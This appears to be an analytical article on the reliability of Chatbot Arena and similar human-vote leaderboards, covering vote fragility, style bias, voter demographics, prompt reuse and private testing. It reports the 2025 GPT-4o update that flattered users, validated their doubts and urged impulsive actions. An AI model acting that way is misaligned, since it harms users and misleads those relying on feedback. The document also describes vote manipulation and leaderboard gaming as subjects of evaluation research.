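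*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the approach to adding and reversing votes, and applied it to seven datasets. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change the leader. When votes were removed instead, the new method needed five removals and Huang and colleagues' method needed two. On WebDev Arena, the figures were 179 and 18. Both methods find a set of votes that changes the leader, but not always the smallest one, so the lower figures are better estimates of the minimum.

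### Near-ties and margins of error

These numbers are not alarming when two models are nearly tied. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,001 battles. Removing three of its wins, or 0.03% of the votes, puts the other ahead. But the 95% margin of error on its win count is about 98, so the original lead was too small to show which model is better. Benchmarks have the same weakness. If one model beats another by a single question on MMLU, removing two of the 14,079 questions can reverse their order.

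Removing 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games is enough to change the top-ranked team, even though the results of games don't depend on anyone's taste. The top of a ranking is fragile when two competitors are almost equal, so fragility there is not evidence of bad voters.

The larger gap between the two leading models is a simpler explanation for MT-Bench's robustness than the one Huang and colleagues propose. MT-Bench compares only six models, and GPT-4 led clearly. Huang and colleagues think the ranking was more robust because MT-Bench used expert voters and carefully written questions. But Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing 13 of the same 3,355 votes, or 0.39%, was enough to change which model came second, where the voters and questions were the same and only the size of the gap differed.

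Percentages also make large datasets look more fragile than small ones. In a contest between two models, erasing a barely statistically significant lead takes about 3.4% of the votes when there are 3,355 votes, but only 0.8% when there are 57,477. This explains only a small part of the difference between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, but it shows that a tiny percentage does not necessarily mean the data are poor.

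When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed in any of the other datasets. The overall order is more stable than the top spot. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 Chatbot Arena votes that would most disrupt the whole ranking. By their measure of agreement between the old and new rankings, only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. A few bad votes therefore hardly affect whether a model ranks near the top or in the middle.

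### What the margins leave out

Readers who use the margins of error can avoid most of the problem at the top of the ranking. But the site no longer shows tied ranks, so a company can announce a first place that a few votes would reverse, without mentioning the rank spread shown beside it. More votes may not help, because the leading models tend to be close, as the top two were in September 2026.

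The margins of error may be somewhat too narrow. The site's methods treat votes as independent, but one person may vote many times, and similar people may ask similar things. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of the results was 1.71 times what independent votes should produce in the data up to August 2024, and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. If dependence between votes is the cause, the margins should be about 30% wider for the older data and 6% wider for the newer data. Some of the extra variance may come from the formula's poor fit to particular pairs of chatbots.

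The margins also don't cover a small group of votes that all err in the same direction. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test than a simple change of order, requiring the lower-ranked model to finish so far ahead that the two models' margins no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as reversing the order. But for the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, removing 19 votes was enough. The original margins assume that nobody has hand-picked the votes, so this result doesn't make them wrong, but it shows how few biased votes could turn a near-tie into what looks like a clear lead. Leading models now have tens of thousands of votes each, so producing the same effect would take more votes, though a smaller share of the total.

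Careless voting can also distort the ranking. Suppose one vote in twenty is a random click. Between equal models this changes nothing on average, because the win rate stays at 50%. But a strong model that would beat a weak one 95% of the time now wins about 93%, which shrinks the rating gap from 512 points to 443. Random clicks can therefore lower a strong model's rating more if it often meets weak opponents. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, which would let the site give careless votes less weight.

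People can also vote dishonestly. Rui Min and others found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Other researchers, including some of the arena's founders, have proposed defences such as requiring voters to identify themselves, limiting how quickly they can vote and detecting malicious patterns. The test for anomalous voters that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 missed nearly half of them. A margin of error does not protect against this manipulation, because a coordinated group shifts the score itself, and its extra votes make the margin slightly narrower.

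## Studies of what voters reward

A vote doesn't record the voter's reason, so votes alone can't show whether people reward accuracy or only length, tidiness and friendliness. The most direct way to find out is to have someone else check the answers for accuracy.

### Battles judged again by experts

For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written each one, and used search engines to check the facts. Each battle took them three to five minutes.

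| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Original voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, original voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

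Chiang and colleagues took these figures as confirmation that the votes are of decent quality. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mainly because some prompts have no right answer. They attributed the further gap of 5 to 10 points between crowd and experts mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

That range averages two different cases. In the Llama battles, the crowd agreed with the experts about 14 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the difference was about one point, and the crowd agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. So the agreement rates alone don't clearly show that fact-checking made much difference in the GPT-3.5 battles.

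Both experts gave GPT-4-Turbo more wins than the crowd did, against both opponents. The four differences range from 9 battles out of 160, which could be chance, to 21. We would expect this if voters miss errors, since the weaker model presumably makes more of them and so benefits more when they go unnoticed. The crowd's votes put the models in the same order as the experts' votes, but with a smaller gap between them. On the arena's scale, the crowd's 81.2% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama is a lead of about 254 points, while the experts' win rates imply a lead of 329 to 370.

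The chatbots in these comparisons differed widely in quality, though. Errors that voters miss can't easily reverse the order of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, but they might decide between two strong chatbots when one is slightly more accurate and the other presents its answers slightly better. The study included no such pair. The experts had a search engine and more patience, but the original voter had written the prompt and knew what it was for.

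### How style control works

In mid-2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, while the Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. Many readers found this hard to believe. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini wrote in a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

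LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control that August as a first attempt to separate manner from content. For every battle, the site measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. It uses relative differences, which for length means

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Twenty extra tokens therefore count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a difference of 0.33) and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The site rescales the four differences so that their effects are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

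log-odds that A beats B = a − b + g₁ × length + g₂ × lists + g₃ × headings + g₄ × bold

Here a and b are the models' scores, as before, and each g is the weight of one style feature. Fitting the scores and weights together makes each model's score an estimate of how it would do if both answers were alike on all four features.

Suppose models A and B meet in 200 battles. In 100 of them, their answers are equally long, and each model wins 50. In the other 100, A's answer is much longer, and A wins 64. Overall, A has won 57% of the battles, which the ordinary formula converts to a lead of 49 points. With a term for length, the best fit is that the two models are equal and the extra length is worth 100 points. If A's answers had always been longer, the site could not have separated the effect of length from the difference between the models using these battles alone, and would have had to estimate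 the effect of length from other pairs of models.

In the real votes, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equal models, one unit of extra length raises the expected win rate from 50% to 56%, which is equivalent to about 43 points. One unit of extra lists is equivalent to about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, so most of their apparent appeal came from answers with lists tending to be long.

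Five of the models in LMSYS's comparison shared sixth place before the adjustment. They ended up far apart:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

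Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th. Near the top, ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but Grok-2 fell from joint second to fifth, and the May version of GPT-4o rose from fifth to joint second. LMSYS's announcement lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it gained only one place on hard prompts. The suspicion about GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini was largely right, because a good part of their standing depended on how their answers looked.

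Style control has since become a regular part of the site's method. In its current FAQ, Arena cites it as a reason for using the Bradley–Terry model, which extends easily to extra features. LMArena's released ranking code covers the style-controlled leaderboard, so outsiders can run the adjustment themselves. The style weights seem fairly steady. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found little change in them in votes from April to July 2025. But they don't carry over to every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its web search leaderboard and returned that leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied why.

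### Deserved and undeserved effects of style

In the example of A and B, A won 64 of the 100 battles in which it wrote more. A may have padded its answers and impressed voters with their length, or it may have worked through those problems step by step, which the users needed. The votes, lengths and adjusted scores would be the same either way, but in the second case style control would take away points that A had earned.

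LMSYS acknowledges this problem with its observational analysis, and gives the example of a written-out chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Formatting can also improve an answer. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a comparison of three phones is easier to read as a table, so some of the weight on lists must reflect their usefulness. A regression gives one number for the whole effect of lists and can't separate the part that comes from their usefulness.

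Refusals make the difficulty worse because they are normally short. If Claude loses a battle because it declined a harmless request, a formula that adjusts for length will probably attribute part of the loss to brevity and count that part less against Claude, even though the user got no answer. LMSYS suggested that common refusal phrases could be added as a separate feature, but the 2024 version didn't include them.

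The adjustment can also be too weak, because it covers only the features the site chose to count. An adjusted score still includes the effects of tone, fluency and confidence, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of substance.

The choice of which style features to adjust for can change an arena's rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena, a chat service that occasionally interrupts a user's ordinary conversation to offer two anonymous answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, even though both appeared side by side. Scale AI guessed that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, and added loading time to its style features.

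That choice is debatable. Some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. If the extra reasoning produced a better answer, the adjustment penalizes the model for what made it good. Users of a chat service do care about speed, and one might want a ranking that takes the wait into account, but the penalty should then be based on how much people mind waiting rather than on how much the wait impresses them.

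The case for adjusting is much clearer for OpenAI's o3. Its programming interface often returned unformatted text, which Scale AI showed to users unchanged. Adjusting for formatting alone lifted o3 from ninth to fifth. Anyone using o3 through a product that formats its answers would want the adjusted ranking.

A randomised trial could measure how strongly formatting influences votes. If voters saw the same answer in two layouts, assigned at random, any difference in votes would be due to the layout. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running such trials. Finding out whether voters were right to be influenced would also require testing whether the layout they favoured helped them understand more.

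### Errors in attractive answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji put together a set of deliberately flawed answers and asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Clumsy writing is easier to notice than a factual error, which readers can spot only if they already know the facts.

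Confidence has a similar effect. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers that were more or less assertive, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors annotators perceived. The annotators were marking errors rather than choosing a favourite, so the bias goes beyond a taste for confident prose, and asking voters to concentrate on accuracy would not remove it. This is consistent with the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which paid evaluators accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained.

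These early studies used answers from models that are now far out of date. Sun and colleagues provide evidence from 2026 with DSArena, where users compare complete reports on their own data and can tick reasons for their votes. In the 1,751 votes with a reason, users chose completeness in 60.9%, accuracy in 48.5% and better charts in 31.8%.

Sun and colleagues checked which measurable features predicted a win, controlling for the competing models and eight other features. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures raised a report's odds of winning by 68%, and the same increase in tables raised them by 58%. A longer running time helped about as much as tables did. Extra words made no detectable difference. The wordier report won 68.3% of the time, but apparently because it also tended to contain more of the other features. The large weight on length in the chatbot arena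 may similarly reflect what the extra words contain, which the arena's formula does not measure.

The researchers also had three language models judge 500 of the same comparisons. In 37 of them, all three judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these 37 cases, while the human users chose it in 40.5%. In one case, about survival analysis (the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen), the user preferred the report with stronger charts. Two of the judges preferred the other report because it handled incomplete follow-up properly and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

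The users picked the more correct report 15 times out of 37, which is compatible with choosing at random. The three judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so their better record partly reflects agreement with their own judgments. Still, if the users had given correctness much weight, they should have chosen the more correct reports well over half the time, and they didn't. They were looking at their own data for a purpose they cared about, so their choices are better explained by how hard it is to spot a misused statistical test than by a lack of interest.

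### Tone and flattery

Style control at first did not adjust for tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added an adjustment for tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. Meta had customised that Llama model to optimise for human preference, according to an LMArena statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

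The 64% overstates the effect of cheerfulness because it doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. In the full formula, the weight of a very positive tone was 0.0285, about an eighth of the weight of length, and the number of emojis had almost no effect. Tone is also hard to separate from quality. LMArena's own example of a negative answer replies to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot scolds the user for specifying that Sally is a girl, then wrongly concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could have rejected that answer because of its error rather than its tone.

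Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these answers respond to requests such as "Roast me", where a polite answer fails the task.

Being friendly is different from telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of the second, an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

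The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model did well on nearly every formal measure. These included OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the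 users who had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

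The episode was partly a failure of user votes. The side-by-side choices in the A/B test, which closely resemble arena votes, favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. The static tests also missed the problem, because nobody had written one for sycophancy. That gap is fairly easy to close, and OpenAI said it was adding such tests to its release process. Sycophancy is harder to correct in a preference signal, since the people giving it were sincerely pleased. The case doesn't show how much flattery affects the arena's ranking. A chatbot has few chances to flatter a stranger asking about a film, compared with months of personal conversation, and ChatGPT's memory of its users, one suspected cause of the sycophancy, plays no part in an anonymous battle.

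User feedback also helped expose the problem, and was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend. People can like an answer when they read it but dislike the pattern after two days. Arena users vote immediately, so their votes record only the first opinion.

### Requests that only the user can judge

These studies all measure how far votes fall short of correctness, but many requests have no single correct answer. If someone asks for a toast for her sister's wedding, an expert with a search engine can check the name of the church, but she is the one who can judge whether the joke about the caravan holiday will make the family laugh. If she prefers the warmer of two drafts, her preference is most of what makes that draft better, not a biased estimate of its quality. Likewise, the users who asked for a roast and voted for the nastier answer were the best judges available.

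Arena argues more generally that understanding human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems built for human use. LMSYS applied this argument to style when it introduced the adjustment, writing that people care about "not just what you say, but how you say it". Sun and colleagues extend it to technical work. A user reading an analysis of her own data often wants to find the main result quickly, and a good chart helps. They add that a judge who heavily rewards caveats and diagnostic checks can undervalue useful exploration and clear communication.

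The argument is right about the toast but weaker about the analysis. A clear chart is valuable because it conveys a result, so a clear chart of a wrong result makes matters worse. The user is the authority on whether she could follow the report and whether it addressed her question, but she has no special authority on whether the statistical test was valid. A single vote combines all of these judgments, and most requests involve some mixture of them. Even the toast includes a date and a name that could be wrong.

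Asking voters for their reasons helps a little to separate the qualities they reward. On DSArena, Claude Opus 5 led both the overall ranking and the votes that mentioned completeness or better charts, while GPT-5.6 Sol led the votes that mentioned accuracy. Someone who needs a dependable analysis might reasonably look at the accuracy ranking first, though it is based on what voters believed about the reports' accuracy.

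## Who votes, what they ask and how their standards change

An arena works much like an opinion survey, except that it accepts any visitor and any question instead of choosing respondents to resemble a population, as a pollster does. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* notes that Arena's data (2026) reflect users' decisions both to visit the site and to vote.

### The voters and their prompts

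In 2024 Chiang and colleagues warned that their voters would mostly be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. They also thought prompts typed into a chat page might not resemble the work businesses and specialists give language models.

The prompts cover many topics. A clustering program found 600 among the prompts submitted by January 2024, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. But many small topics can belong to the same field. Jung, Lee and colleagues (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026) sorted 135,634 battles from April to July 2025 into broader groups and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Singh and colleagues point to a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mention Chaucer. They also note that the site capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which kept out long documents.

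The mix of languages in prompts has changed a great deal. Singh and colleagues found that English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. Another count in the same paper shows a smaller change, with the share of non-English prompts rising from 23.9% to 43.5%. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

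These shifts can move scores even if no model changes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles in Russian and 50% in every other language. The growth of Russian from 1% to 15.7% of prompts would add about 10 points to its score. A model that left the site before the shift would not get this increase.

### Repeated prompts

Fresh prompts are supposed to protect an arena from contamination, so Singh and colleagues looked for repeated prompts in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Exact repeats of 7.3% of the December prompts appeared in January, and the share rises to 9% if near-identical wording also counts.

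Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked at 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and presented the result more favourably. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. In 2026, Arena put the share of new daily queries at about 80%. These figures are consistent with those of Singh and colleagues. Arena used a looser definition of similarity, by which about a quarter of the 2024 prompts still resembled one from an earlier day.

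Some repeated prompts give a company nothing to study. Many repeats come from one person asking several pairs of models the same question on the same day, and 2.1% of prompts are just greetings. The site is right to limit how many votes on greetings it counts. In the data Jung and colleagues studied, when the prompt was a greeting, voters picked a winner in 79% of battles, even though the answers often barely differed.

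Popular test questions are a bigger problem. The same data contain 205 versions of "How many r's are there in strawberry?" Arena found that people ask such questions when a new model comes out. It also found that the share of fresh prompts dropped in the week of an update to GPT-4o in August 2024. Predictable prompts are therefore most common when a new model gets its first score.

If preparing for the 7.3% of prompts that recur exactly let a company win 75% of those battles instead of 50%, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 51.8%. By this rough calculation, it would gain about 13 points, equal to the gap between seventh and joint eighteenth place in November 2026. The true gain should be smaller because votes for repeated prompts are limited.

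Live questions are hard to memorise, but a developer can still use old prompts to train for them, since next month's users will ask for similar kinds of help. In Cohere's training experiment, adding arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard. Companies with more of the arena's data can do more of this training. Memorising popular benchmarks, however, would hardly help a model in battles, since fewer than 1% of the arena's prompts appear in them, according to Arena.

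### Recruited voters

Researchers can recruit voters to find out how much the choice of voters matters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, an arena run by Prolific, a company that finds participants for research. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They recruited these people from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topics but had to send at least three messages before judging. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and only 2.4% were for technical help.

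Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model by this measure. It also led the votes LMArena published in July 2025, so volunteers and recruited participants agreed on the leader even though their conversations were very different.

Further down the ranking, the order depended on who was voting. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of two or three places may reflect a very small difference in preference. But chance should affect the political and ethnic rankings about as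 much as the age rankings, which suggests that much of the age effect is real.

The HUMAINE voters also judged four qualities. They rated the models as tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but as tied overall in only 10%. Ordinary conversations may give people little chance to see whether a model is safe, so a clear overall preference is weak evidence about safety.

An earlier project covered more countries but had far fewer people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21 models from 1,500 participants, including representative samples from Britain and the United States. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and the small model Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. These shifts are among the largest, and the researchers found that chance could change the order of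 the top ten in samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the arena, and some open models, such as Zephyr-7B, did much better. This may be due to the topics rather than the people. Kirk and colleagues had asked PRISM participants to hold some conversations about values and controversial subjects, and Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything. No model pleased everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they picked it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

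SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's rival arena, is less representative than its publicity suggests. Scale AI advertises "representative rankings" from users who are "not limited to hobbyists or tech enthusiasts". The company verifies its users, and only 12.4% of their prompts are about coding. But Scale AI's technical report shows that 88.6% of users have a college degree, their median age is 31 and only 7.4% are 55 or older. They are contributors to Scale AI's platform who vote voluntarily and without pay in return for free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The sample is more varied than a group of AI enthusiasts, but it includes too few older people to be a good guide to what retired people want.

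Scale AI can compare professions because it has verified details about its voters. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 battles and found that a voter's profession affected the choice of model even after accounting for the prompt's topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. The overall effect is statistically clear but small. The test statistic was 305, compared with about 209 expected by chance, and in a dataset this large the difference amounts to less than a thousandth of a bit of extra information per vote. Profession therefore rarely helps to predict a vote, though it may still matter a lot for a particular task.

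### Disagreement within the arena's own votes

Other researchers have looked for group differences in the arena's existing data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compares votes on English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts and finds pairs of models whose relative ranking reverses between languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that 72.28% of about 89,000 decisive votes cancel each other out, and argues that the overall ranking does not represent users around the world.

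The 72% figure shows that individual battles are hard to predict, but it does not show that language groups disagree. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, the 36 losses cancel 36 of the wins, so 72% of the votes cancel even though the winner is clear. The same would happen if all voters had identical tastes and the better model varied from prompt to prompt.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) built a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings. A correlation of 0.04 would make the leaderboard almost useless to a typical user. But people's tastes can't depend on the formula used, so much of the disagreement with the overall ranking probably comes from trying to rank many models using one person's votes.

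### Rankings with the reader's own weights

Readers with particular needs could also choose which votes count. Jung and colleagues built a leaderboard that sorts the arena's prompts into 53 mid-level topics, which are divided into 400 narrower ones. A reader selects topics, looks at example prompts and sets each topic's weight, and the program recalculates the ranking. A company making a tutoring service, for example, could drop programming prompts and give more weight to school subjects.

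The rankings for home maintenance and applied engineering both correlated above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation was 0.70 for front-end web development and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

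Some of this reshuffling must be due to chance. If the battles were spread evenly, each model would have fewer than 100 in a mid-level topic and about 13 in a narrow one, so a reader who picks a very specific mixture of topics may get a very unreliable ranking.

New weights also can't correct votes that were wrong. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to 2,143 mathematics prompts. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. A reader who gives mathematics more weight therefore gets a ranking of the models people preferred on mathematics problems, which only partly reflects which models solved them. Ten people with experience of AI tried the tool in individual interviews, but a qualitative study this small can't establish whether the tool helps readers choose better models.

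### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Even if the voters and prompts stayed the same, people might come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models with fixed versions, such as dated releases from OpenAI and open models whose files anyone can download, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. Since the models had not changed, any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, the prompts or the way the site and its suppliers ran the models.

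The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on different parts of the data:

| Votes on the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
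|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, per month of arrival | 1.25 |

Individual voters became harsher over time, so the harsher average verdict was not just the result of sceptics replacing tolerant enthusiasts. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. However, Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

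The relative verdicts followed a different pattern. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval for its total change over those seven months ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. Voters rejected both answers more often, but when they chose one, they favoured the stronger model as often as before. The 2023 result is less clear, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and then levelled off.

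Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and prompt length lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. But the data contain no text, so the researchers had to rely on labels, and prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. The best test would use identical prompts. For prompts that recur often, the rise was 1.61 points, but there were so few votes that the true figure could be zero. Harder prompts may explain part of the rise, but only if prompts became harder in ways the labels almost entirely missed.

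Chen and colleagues think that voters became used to better models. The timing fits, but average model strength on the site rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit too. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next, so if better models raised expectations, they did so gradually. The votes also can't show whether people expect more or have become better at spotting faults.

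Rising standards among voters are mostly not a problem for rankings, which depend on relative verdicts, but they may shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose a model wins two thirds of its decisive votes against another, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56% because more people reject both answers. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, the model's lead falls from about 83 points to 66, although voters' preference between the two hasn't changed.

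Absolute verdicts are much harder to compare over time. A company that tracked how often people rejected its model would wrongly conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. Of the 18 models with enough votes to test separately, 17 appeared to decline, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change measured on pairs of other unchanged models, the average fell to 0.19 points. An arena can therefore correct for most of the drift by keeping some old models in its battles.

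The uncorrected figures can also hide progress. The researchers estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet across all battles, people called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The later figure still fairly measures how often people were dissatisfied that month, which a company needs to know if it wants to satisfy its current users.

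## Audits of how the leaderboard is run

Even with the same voters, prompts and standards, an arena's ranking depends on its operators' decisions about which models enter battles, how often each one appears, when it stops appearing and which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which also includes the experiment on tuning with arena data, mainly audits those decisions. Singh and colleagues combined about 2 million battles with the leaderboard's update history, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

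Most of the battles came from the site's published data, which leaves out unreleased models. To find those, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. They acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong, and published the code names so that companies could correct any mistakes.

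Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, had been entering models since March 2024. The audit began after one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. The researchers asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. As a competitor, Cohere has an interest in finding the leaderboard unfair, so the paper's conclusions about favouritism are best judged separately from its counts, which the site mostly accepted.

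### Private tests

Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models in battles in the month before Meta launched Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Google had 10 on the main arena, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta may have had more models than Google partly because the three months of data collection happened to include a big Meta launch.

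Earlier rankings showed signs of the same practice. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model retook the lead a day later. Companies rarely develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

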